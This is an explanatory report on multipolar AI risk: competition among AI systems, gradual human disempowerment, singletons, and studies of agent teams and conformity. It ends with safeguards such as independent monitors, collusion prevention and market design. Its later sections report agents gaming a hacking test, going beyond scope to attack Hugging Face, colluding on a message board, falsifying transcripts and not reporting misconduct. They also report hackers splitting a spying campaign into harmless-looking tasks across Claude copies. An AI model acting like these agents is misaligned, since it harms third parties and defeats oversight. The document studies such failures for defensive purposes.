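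Humans would keep their wealth only if ems respected their property. Hanson compares these humans to retirees today, "who we rarely kill or steal from". But retirees can vote, and many have children who love them. Ems would at least have human minds, and they might feel grateful to the people who made them possible. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two by the calendar and doesn't know what would follow, so even an em society that respected human property would protect humans only briefly.

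The economist Bryan Caplan objects in a 2016 Econlib post that employers would copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. If Caplan is right, much of the love, religion and friendship that Hanson describes would disappear. In another post that year, Caplan agrees that Hanson's scenario is very bright for biological humans.

Hanson's book assumes that brain emulations arrive before other kinds of AI are halfway to human-level ability. AI has since advanced far faster than brain emulation, so competition would probably begin among systems that are not copies of people. That weakens his reasons for expecting gratitude and for thinking that the workers' lives would be worth living.

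### Failures with no single culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how ordinary business could lead to human extinction. Companies buy AI tools that recommend more profitable decisions. The tools work so well that companies let them take over management, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies start to trade more with one another, in materials, machines and factories, and less with people. Regulators struggle to follow what the companies are doing, and many people are reluctant to stop something that has made them richer. Eventually, this "production web" uses up resources that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

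If one company refused to automate, a competitor would take its place. Critch calls the production web a robust agent-agnostic process because it leads to the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Shutting down the most dangerous AI would prevent a takeover by that AI, but it would hardly slow the production web.

The companies have owners, though, and at first those owners are human. Shareholders who saw farmland disappearing could order their companies to protect it. The story therefore works only if the AI managers stop obeying their owners, which is an ordinary failure of alignment in many places at once, or if the owners fall into a trap like the one on the lake. Someone who closes a polluting factory bears the whole cost but gets only a tiny share of the cleaner air. Pollution laws have often solved this problem, but they work only if a government can still enforce them.

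*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why governments might lose that ability, or stop using it for people's benefit. Institutions serve people partly because people can vote, choose what to buy and decide which ideas to spread, and partly because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that mistreats too many people loses revenue and risks a strike or a mutiny. If AI did the work, funded the state and guarded it, the government could ignore its citizens with little risk to itself.

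Humans' loss of influence in one area would then worsen their losses in others. Companies run by AI could use their wealth to change the law, and AI-made news and entertainment could change what voters ask for. Kulveit and colleagues think that humans could permanently lose their influence this way without any AI seizing power, and might eventually lose the resources they need to live.

Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a partial test, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a large source of revenue that needs few workers. Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals, police and army, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need them at all.

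AI advisers might also warn people early. Their warnings would help most with problems that one person, company or country can solve alone, and less when everyone understands the danger but each expects to lose by acting first.

### Harm from conflict between AIs

Rival AIs may fight as well as trade, and a war between them could kill humans who took no part in it. Russia and Japan fought most of their land war of 1904–05 in Manchuria, which belonged to neutral China, and thousands of Chinese civilians died. AIs at war would have good reason to attack power grids, communications and factories, and those attacks would also cut off humans' supplies of food and water. Even without a war, an arms race could harm people if it took land and energy they needed.

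Caring about humans could even make an agent easier to threaten. Suppose a misaligned agent can poison a region's farmland using 1 unit of resources, and an aligned agent would give up 20 units to prevent it. The misaligned agent might demand 15. It would have no reason to make this threat to an agent that was indifferent to humans. The aligned agent could try to become known for never giving in, but humans would suffer whenever a rival tested this.

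Intelligent agents would try to avoid wars, because both sides usually lose by fighting. They would then have to verify each other's weapons, which can be very difficult even with open code. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write software for checking nuclear warheads that would look legitimate to expert judges but secretly approve fakes. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Superintelligent inspectors would be better at finding such tricks, but the programmers hiding them would be superintelligent too.

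### The case for a singleton

A singleton could stop all these processes at once, because nobody could gain by defying it. It could ban weapons, punish anyone who started a war and make every fish farm run a filter. It could also change which agents grow fastest. In the first calculation, a 1% tax on agents that spend nothing on humans would remove their whole advantage. Bostrom argued in 2004 that under some conditions, global coordination of this kind would be the only way to prevent competition from eliminating everything we value.

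Alexander likewise puts his hope in a "Gardener", a power that would optimise the world for human values. He considers a strict society that closes itself off from competition, but concludes that it would probably lose to foreign rivals that lack its constraints. A Gardener that controlled only part of the world would also face less constrained rivals, as the careful farmer on the lake does.

Wei Dai makes a related argument about safety research. Each new type of AI may need new safety methods, and developers can't develop them all in advance. If a new type arrives every six months and making it safe takes one more month, careful developers will have deployed 12 types after seven years, while careless ones will have deployed 14, and the gap will keep growing. Dai argues that people who think their values are simple, or who don't plan far ahead, will not wait, and that only a singleton can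 make them wait. Even if careful people kept what they already owned on Earth, nearly all new wealth would go to others.

Assadi sees three ways to escape competitive pressure: a world government, strong cooperation among several powers, or a large advantage for defence. The last would let people ignore their competitors, as some hunter-gatherers once could on remote islands that farmers had no ships to reach. If none of the three arises, Assadi thinks competition will probably shape the future, so the chance that it does is at least the product of the chances that each is missing. With a 60% chance of no world government, a 70% chance of no strong cooperation if there is no world government, and a 70% chance of no defensive advantage if there is neither, the result is 29%. But someone who gave each of the three a 63% chance of arising if the earlier ones did not would get only 5%. The case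 for a singleton is therefore much weaker for people who expect treaties or defences to work.

### One irreversible error

A singleton powerful enough to stop harmful competition could also stop anyone from correcting its mistakes. Even well-meaning builders might give it the wrong goal, or the right goal in words that it later applied badly. They might also give it exactly the values they intended, but ones that later generations would have rejected. For example, a world government that had permanently enforced the moral views of 1700 would probably have kept slavery.

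As a rough example, a singleton built now might have a 30% chance of a good result, while waiting for more research might raise that chance to 60%. If competition destroyed 10% of the future's potential value in the meantime, waiting would give an expected 54% of that value, compared with 30% for building now. Waiting would be better as long as competition destroyed less than half of the value.

The opportunity to form a singleton might not last. Once agents that cared only about growth were strong enough, they could refuse to join a singleton that would tax them, or build one of their own. People who expect competition to take effect slowly can wait for better alignment methods, but those who expect it to take effect within a few years have to choose between the risk of creating a singleton before those methods are ready and the risk of waiting until it is too late.

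A singleton with limited powers might reduce the danger. It could prevent wars and a few destructive practices while leaving everything else to people and smaller agents, as Bostrom's definition allows. It would still have to stop anyone from overthrowing it, so an error in its basic rules could be permanent. It would also have to control selection among its own parts, or it could develop what Millidge calls "mind cancer", in which some of the smaller minds inside a large one begin to reproduce at the expense of the whole.

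### Patient agents with good values

Competition doesn't necessarily remove concern for humans. An agent that wants to help humans in the distant future has the same reason to gather resources now as an agent that wants to make paperclips. In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined whether aligned agents could keep their share of influence, however small, by copying their rivals' strategies. If they can, the agents that lose out are those that spend their resources early. Assadi traces the idea of competing first and spending later to a 2012 essay by Shulman and a 2013 essay by Christiano.

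A patient agent, which delays spending, ends up with far more resources. After 1,000 generations, an agent that spent 1% of its resources in each generation would have 0.004% of what it would have had by spending nothing. But humans can't wait 1,000 generations for food, so even a patient agent has to spend enough to keep them alive.

An agent could protect humans with little disadvantage if the resources this took stayed the same while the agent grew. Suppose protection takes 1% of the agent's initial resources in every generation, and whatever remains doubles. In the long run, the agent ends up with only 2% less than an agent that never protected anyone, because the fixed amount soon becomes a tiny share of its resources. If what remains grows by 10% per generation, the agent ends up with 11% less. If it doesn't grow at all, protection uses up everything within 100 generations. Selection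 is therefore a much smaller threat to humans in a fast-growing economy than in one that has stopped growing because it has reached its limits.

Christiano recognised that the assumption could fail in several ways. Aligned AI might be weaker or harder to build than misaligned AI, and if it grew even 1% more slowly per generation, the first calculation would apply again. Humans need a habitable planet, so attackers can use weapons that would be useless for defending humans. AIs might persuade people to change their minds or give up their resources. Misaligned AIs might cooperate more easily with one another than with AIs that answer to humans. Some people won't try to gain long-term influence, because they would rather use their wealth now.

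### Successors with the same values

Patience helps only if an agent's later versions still want what it wanted. Error correction and resets to a saved state could help preserve those goals. In the Price equation, perfect copying makes the second term zero, and strategy stealing makes the first term zero. Together they would keep average concern for humans constant forever.

However, perfect copying may slow an agent's growth. An agent that cares what its successors want has to check each new design, while one that is happy for any successor to have power can try bold designs immediately. If checking slowed growth by 1% per generation, careful agents that began with half of all resources would have 27% after 100 generations and almost nothing after 1,000. Competition would then favour agents that were careless about their values, even if copying was technically perfect.

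A reckless agent also takes a risk, because it may create a successor that turns against it, just as colonies have broken away from the empires that founded them. Some of the agents that spread fastest might therefore have little in common with those that created them, and some might destroy each other. Whether this risk outweighs the speed gained by carelessness depends on how hard it is to check a successor's goals, which should get easier as researchers learn to read the goals inside AI systems.

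### Competition that rewards cooperation

In a December 2025 talk, Millidge questions whether competition destroys values. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. It undermines the first calculation, which relied on the faster type keeping its 1% advantage however common it became.

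Millidge also argues that competition produced human kindness. A group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone, and friendship, loyalty and anger at cheats help hold a group together. AIs might cooperate even better than humans, because they could remember every betrayal and perhaps read one another's thoughts.

Millidge expects values like ours to develop only if agents have roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, ways to communicate, and repeated dealings in which reputation matters. The agents must also be unable to calculate the best moment for every betrayal, so that following general rules such as "don't steal" serves them better. A superintelligence might not have this limitation, and could cooperate for centuries and then stop once cooperation no longer benefited it. Some agents might also merge or grow far stronger than the others, and Millidge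 thinks the process could still end in a singleton.

Readers who discussed the talk objected that AIs could cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Companies keep agreements and protect their reputations, but a world of only companies would have nobody in it to care about. Humans also cooperate in very large groups, and have used that ability to take over other animals' habitats.

Cooperation spreads among agents that can help or harm one another, so humans would need something to offer. In Klein's interview, Hanson compares workers whom machines outperform at almost every task to horses after cars arrived. Humans would also be slow partners. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person would experience an hour's wait for an answer as about six weeks. Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to AI systems so that people could take part. This would make people useful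 partners only if a connected person contributed more than another AI that cost the same to run.

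## Checking whether a group of aligned agents is itself aligned

Estimates of how many aligned agents humans need usually assume that such agents behave as well in a group as they do alone. This can be false even if no agent's values change. Suppose ten agents would each let humans shut them down, but each also has the job of restarting any other agent that stops. If humans shut them down one at a time, the group would keep running even though no agent resisted its own shutdown.

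People can exploit this. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude for a spying campaign. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how the hackers had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which they then gave to other copies of Claude. A copy that might have refused the whole campaign had little reason to refuse its own part. Groups can also go wrong when nobody is trying to misuse them.

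### How good conduct can fail to add up

An agent with a narrow role can miss the harm in a plan. For example, an agent that only forecasts the revenue from a loan may never consider who will struggle to repay it.

Important facts can also get lost between agents. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated service company run by five agents, in which an outage at a medical customer lasted long enough to require a credit and a review. The finance agent's note mentioned the timing of a release but not the decision to hold up its approval. The engineering agent relied on that note and also left out the decision, and the operations agent updated the work order to match. The billing system ended up with the outage clock stopped, as if the company owed nothing. When decisive evidence reached all five agents, they wrote five more reports without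 correcting anything.

A single agent in the same scenario kept the record accurate. But the effect was hard to produce, and it did not appear when the agents shared one lasting document or when the scenario looked too much like a test of honesty. The experiment therefore shows that such errors can happen, but not how often they do.

Responsibility can also become so diffuse that a group is less likely to catch a serious problem than one agent would be. Suppose an agent working alone has a 50% chance of catching it. If ten agents each relied on the others and so had only a 5% chance, they would all miss it 60% of the time. Agents may also conform, assuming something is acceptable because others are doing it.

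### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of these problems. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model.

Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another until one of them wrote a proposal for the client. Each task resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or person. In one, a bank wanted to earn more from lending, and its most profitable customers included poor households and minority communities that often paid late fees. This resembled the case of Countrywide, a lender that paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory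 lending.

A software team did the other two tasks. A project manager divided the work among programmers, who approved one another's code. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would get the most views, using data in which false stories tended to get more. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

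For the consultancy, seven AI models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on its value to the client and on its ethics. The ethics score measured how well the proposal fitted principles adapted from Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to train its models' conduct. For the software, the researchers ran the programs and measured either views and the share of false articles, or cost and the share of sepsis cases missed. They converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

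With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than a single agent on the business goal but worse on ethics. The difference was especially large for the bank. The single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed financial health programmes instead, which scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, according to Shen, Zhu and colleagues' blog post of the same title. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes, keeping them refinancing their loans, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

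Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the seven-point ethics scale, partly because they refused more often and a refusal received the highest ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points, or 1.59 times the typical spread of scores within each group. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the single agents' proposals as more ethical, at 0.72 compared with 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one person rated each of the 74 proposals in this check, and the raters were not experts in ethics.

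The scoring made some conflict between the two goals inevitable. Graders were told to take off business points when a proposal replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, so an agent lost points for turning down an improper request. In the hospital task, a program that treated everyone would miss no cases and get a perfect ethics score, however much money it wasted. A lower ethics score on that task could therefore reflect a different judgement about costs rather than a willingness to do wrong.

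### What went wrong inside the teams

In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to web searches or financial projections mostly just did their tasks. Some of these agents ignored emails from the objectors and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mainly from colleagues who were willing to go ahead. Other agents added warnings to an unethical plan but left the plan in place.

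The news task shows how a team can work against its stated goal. In one run, one agent promised in the team's documentation to minimise misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that favoured articles with high misinformation scores. False stories made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. The team's program got 4.1 million views and the single agent's got 2.7 million.

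Review did not reliably catch such mistakes. In another run, an agent planned a ranking method that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make each agent less careful, because each assumes that another is responsible for ethics. They based this explanation on reading the transcripts and did not test it separately.

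### Which models and structures made a difference

The effect depended heavily on the model, so the "can be" in the paper's title is more accurate than the "are" in one of its headings. The table shows how much the average score, on the scale from 0 to 1, changed when a team did the task instead of a single agent.

| Tasks | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
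|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and the hospital, but the teams also lost most of their business advantage. In the news task, single agents and teams became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap didn't shrink. Better training of individual agents can therefore nearly close the gap in some settings without narrowing it in others.

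Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large gap, but the researchers found no general gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team. Teams running GPT-5-mini were less effective than single agents because they often failed to send emails in the right format. When the researchers graded OpenAI's models against OpenAI's published rules, single agents and teams differed in only some scenarios.

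The structure of the organisation mattered much less. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various hierarchies and email networks. The share of agents told to ignore ethics had the clearest influence on how ethical the proposals were. Adding even a few such agents made proposals less ethical without a proportionate gain in business value.

All the tasks deliberately set profit against ethics, so the results don't measure how often ordinary teams misbehave. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. But the experiment shows that a model can pass a safety test alone and fail the same test as a team, even when nobody has told any member to behave badly.

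### Larger groups and stronger biases

Groups can also develop preferences their members do not have. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simple naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. They gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, and nobody told the agents they belonged to a larger group.

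The researchers used four models and 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". They measured individual bias by how often an agent chose each word before its first round, and collective bias by how often a group settled on each word. To simulate large groups with less computation, they recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then had simulated agents choose words with those probabilities.

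Interaction strengthened some biases, created others and reversed a few. For instance, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Such a reversal can happen if agents start with one word but switch more readily to the other after hearing it.

The outcome was also more predictable in larger groups. Individual GPT-4o agents had almost no preference between "White" and "African", but the probability that a group settled on "African" was 60% with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically 100% with 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

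A majority vote also turns a slight individual leaning into a near-certain result as the group grows, but it would never reverse the voters' preference or create one where none existed. A large group of agents may do either, so testing agents one at a time may not even predict which way the group will lean.

Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", by which they mean a mismatch between the group and its members, not a conflict with human values. It is harmless for agents to settle on one of two words, but a safety test with ten agents could miss a tendency that appears only with a thousand.

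### When a group gets stuck

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly agents follow a majority. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, usually in groups of 50 agents. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and stated which opinion it supported. Agents had no memory of earlier steps and gave no reasons.

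Let *m* be the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone supports the second opinion to 1 when everyone supports the first. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

P(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures conformity, and *h* measures the agent's own bias towards the first opinion.

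Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. When the others are evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, so a group that starts evenly split will usually settle on it. But when 95% of the others support the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 6% of the time. A group that starts there tends to stay there, with about 6% of its members supporting the opinion it would usually have reached from an even split.

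In this model, a group can get stuck if *β* is greater than 1 and the size of the bias is below

√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With *β* at 2, the limit is about 0.27, so a group with a bias of 0.3 would return to its usual opinion. Stronger conformity raises the limit. The formula correctly separated groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered when the researchers started them far from their usual opinion.

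More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where Gemma 3 27B groups could get stuck, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for an OpenAI model. A temporary minority could also cause a lasting change. In one test, 35 agents that never changed their minds joined a group of 50 and shifted its opinion, even after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents caused only a temporary change.

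"Misaligned" here means opposed to the group's usual opinion, and the pairs included cats and dogs as well as political questions. The experiment also encouraged conformity, because agents received little information besides each other's opinions. Agents that could argue or look up facts might recover more easily. Still, an aligned majority might not protect humans if a determined minority could win it over and then leave.

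### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that were not part of an experiment on group behaviour acted together and harmed a real company. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and some of these agents looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another and set up a message board.

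METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

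The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject cheats, and they hoped to find clues about it in Hugging Face's data. OpenAI was not running such a check. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer. Learning about it was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI system made these classifications, and METR did not have time to check them in detail.

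The agents often put the group's project ahead of their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing but could help the others, and some pressed reluctant agents to do the same. One agent sent around 10% of the work assignments on the board while it was active. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

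This example is weak evidence that good agents can form a bad group, because the agents may not have been good individually. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. But the group seems to have made matters worse. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope, then decided to continue, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

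Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. They may have been conforming, or they may have independently made the same choice because they ran on the same model and had the same problem. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give similar agents the same opportunity without a message board. METR could not run that test because it had no access to the main model.

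### Whether the agents checked one another

Many agents understood that the attack was wrong or outside their task, but few acted on that understanding. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.

The agents could veto one another's plans, and at least once this prevented further harm. One agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The objector seems to have been the one that first found a way into Hugging Face. In a different case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none did.

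No agent reported the attack to a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered reporting what others were doing. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job, and some saw no easy way to reach anyone. Others posted their concerns on the message board, where most readers were taking part in the misconduct.

This weakens the hope that some member of a large plot will report it. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that nobody would report it would have been less than one in a thousand. Either each agent's chance was far lower than 1%, or nearly all of them were disposed to make the same choice. The result might have been different if they had had an easy way to contact a human.

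At least 20% of the agents METR examined also showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries METR found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not humans.

METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises, so it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, even though some of the attackers ran on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had deceived Hugging Face, and a second reviewer running on the same model suggested that the act was less worrying because other agents on the board had approved it. METR saw no sign that the reviewers were lying, but could not rule it out.

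### From one developer's agents to rival systems

All this evidence comes from agents with a lot in common. The teams in the consultancy, the naming game and the conformity experiment each ran on a single model, and so did nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The consultants also served the same client, and the attackers were trying to beat the same test, so an agent would have gained nothing for itself by reporting its colleagues.

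An agent working for a competitor might behave differently, since it could be rewarded for exposing misconduct and its different training might help it notice what the others missed. Flint and colleagues found that groups of one model could settle on the opposite word from groups of another, even when their members started with nearly the same preferences. They did not test mixed groups, so it is unclear whether one model's tendencies would offset another's or override them.

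However, different owners do not guarantee independent checks. In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers with competing interests still cooperated against buyers. Unsanctioned cooperation has also occurred among more than one developer's models. Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, although this incident seems to have been less serious.

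OpenAI thinks that its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as sub-agents under a coordinator. Agents from different companies might do the same if their developers used similar training. But training agents to resist outsiders can cause other problems. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated vending business after Anthropic trained it to withstand hostile agents. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training for business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it removed both.

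The evidence therefore counts most strongly against relying on copies of one model to police one another. It is much weaker evidence about agents that have different training and owners and would gain from catching each other. Researchers could test such agents by putting models from several developers in a shared environment, giving some a chance to profit from misconduct, and giving the others an easy way to report it and a reward for doing so.

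## Designing a multi-agent world so that agents check one another

Many agents could be safer than one if they fail independently, defences against attacks work, agents rarely collude, and humans keep enough power to step in. Having many agents doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. Developers and governments can make each one more likely, though doing so involves trade-offs, and can look for signs that it no longer holds.

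### Meeting the conditions

Agents are more likely to fail independently if they run on models that different teams trained in different ways. This matters most for monitors. Anderson says that developers usually monitor agents with a different model, but less often with one from a different family. However, each extra model needs its own safety testing. To check for independence, developers can plant faults and count how many get past each monitor and how many get past both. If two monitors each miss 10% of the faults, about 1% should get past both if their failures are independent. If 6% do, the monitors tend to miss the same faults.

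Defence improves when defenders get new models before the public does, when fixes reach users quickly, and when essential services have backups that run on different software. Giving defenders early access delays public releases, and backup equipment usually stands idle. Defence is failing when attackers can exploit a flaw faster than most users can install the fix.

Collusion is harder when the agents that check one another can communicate only through channels that humans read, and when agents are rewarded for reporting misconduct. But agents that can't share notes repeat one another's work, and shared notes contributed heavily to the mathematics teams' success. Developers could stage plots to test how many agents report them. They also have to watch the whole group. Anderson says that OpenAI cleared its agents' original message board without detecting it, and that the agents later set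 it up again.

Humans keep power as long as they control things that agents need, such as computers, money and legal authority. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* points out that someone could have shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they had not copied their weights elsewhere, but this will not always be the case. Governments could require data centres to know whose agents they run, though this would reduce privacy. Regular drills would show whether a shutdown still works. It would also be a bad sign if people were approving requests they had no time to read. For example, a person who approves 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each.

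In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues for outlawing large swarms because he thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. Such a law would have banned the 10,000-agent effort on the Navier–Stokes problem. It would also be hard to enforce, since one person could start a thousand small teams and let them exchange messages.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a broad set of safeguards in *Distributional AGI Safety*. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task people routinely do. It starts from the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which holds that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own.

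An agent could take an order for a financial report that it could not produce alone, and hire others to find the filings, extract the figures and run the analysis. Businesses have a reason to build such groups because a cheap specialist is often good enough. Common communication standards let agents from different companies find and hire one another. As the network grows, it can do more kinds of task, and a single better program for assigning the work might even make its abilities general suddenly.

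People might not notice if a network of agents became able to do things that no single agent can. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network that belongs to thousands of companies is never released as a whole, so there is no equivalent point at which to test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups can do when no member can, and looking for clusters of agents that keep working closely together.

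The prediction looks weaker than it did in 2025. The paper describes models that could not finish long tasks, and the best models have since become much better at them. One model can now do most of the work in the financial example. But the safeguards don't depend on the prediction. As the paper says, they would be just as useful if every agent in the network were generally intelligent.

### Four layers of safeguards

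Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers, in the hope that each will catch what the others miss.

Market design sets the rules under which agents deal with one another. Agents would trade in a sandbox, an environment with a few monitored connections to the internet, banks and power grids. They would pay for the harm they do to others. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee, because the duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for everyone. A tiny charge for each message would discourage agents from flooding one another. At a tenth of a cent per message, 20 messages would cost two cents and a million would cost $1,000. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity that rose suddenly.

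Each agent would have to meet baseline safety requirements before joining the multi-agent system. It would have to resist manipulation by other agents, keep records that people can audit, and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to. Overseers would also have to be able to stop any work the agent had passed on to others. Otherwise, a job could continue after the agent that started it had shut down.

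Monitoring is meant to catch problems that the rules did not anticipate. Humans and AI systems would watch for groups of agents that gather resources or suddenly become more capable. Some of the thresholds they use would be secret, so that agents could not stay just below them. Testers would attack whole groups of agents as well as single ones. Investigators would need tools to trace an accident back through thousands of messages.

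Regulation can also constrain agents from outside the market. Courts could hold a group of agents responsible as one body, insurers could charge more for riskier agents, and governments could limit how much computing power one group controls. International standards would keep dangerous agents from moving to a country without rules.

The sandbox has a basic difficulty, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. An agent economy is valuable only if it affects the outside world, and every connection that lets it do so could also let harm out. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so buyers who can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones will choose the unsafe ones. A trusted certificate would help buyers tell the difference.

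The layers also have to fail for different reasons, which is unlikely if the same AI model does the checking in every layer.

### Which parts people have tried

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures still need development. Some are already in use. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, and US exchanges halted all trading four times in March 2020. AI developers attack their own models to find weaknesses and run agents in closed environments, though the Hugging Face incident showed that agents can get out.

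*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes Project Deal, a week-long trial of an agent market that Anthropic ran in December 2025. Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 employees without human intervention. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. Sellers with the stronger model earned more for the same items, and buyers with the stronger model paid less. A broken folding bike sold for $65 in a simulated run with the stronger model and $38 in one with the weaker model. People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did.

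A regulator who waits for complaints would miss this kind of harm. But the trial provides little evidence about hostile agents, because all the traders were colleagues and all the agents were Claude models.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from much the same team, recommends small supervised trials with a specific purpose, such as managing a university campus's energy use. These trials could test the safeguards where a failure would do limited damage. They would be less informative about agents capable enough to recognise a trial and behave well until it ended.

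### Drexler on preventing collusion

Drexler argued in a 2019 report, and again in AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that humans can safely use AI systems they don't trust, as long as the systems have good reasons not to cover for one another. Collusion is hardest when there are many different systems with separate tasks and little contact, and any one of them can stop it by exposing the rest.

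Drexler points out that designers have ordinary reasons to prefer the conditions that make collusion hard. Competing systems propose better plans, and independent critics find more faults. Humans would use the critics' advice to choose a plan, and other systems would carry it out and report on progress.

Adding critics can give each one a reason to report a plot. Suppose a critic gains 10 if it stays silent and the plot succeeds, loses 5 if it stays silent and another critic exposes the plot, and gains 2 if it reports the plot itself. Silence is the better choice only if the chance that all the others stay silent is above 47%. If each of the others has an independent 90% chance of staying silent, that chance is 66% in a group of five and 39% in a group of ten. Even a critic that cares only about its own reward therefore does better by reporting in the larger group. If the critics are copies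 that all decide alike, the chance stays at 90% however many there are.

More critics also produce more false alarms. If each independently rejects 2% of harmless plans by mistake, ten critics who can each veto a plan will block about 18% of the harmless ones.

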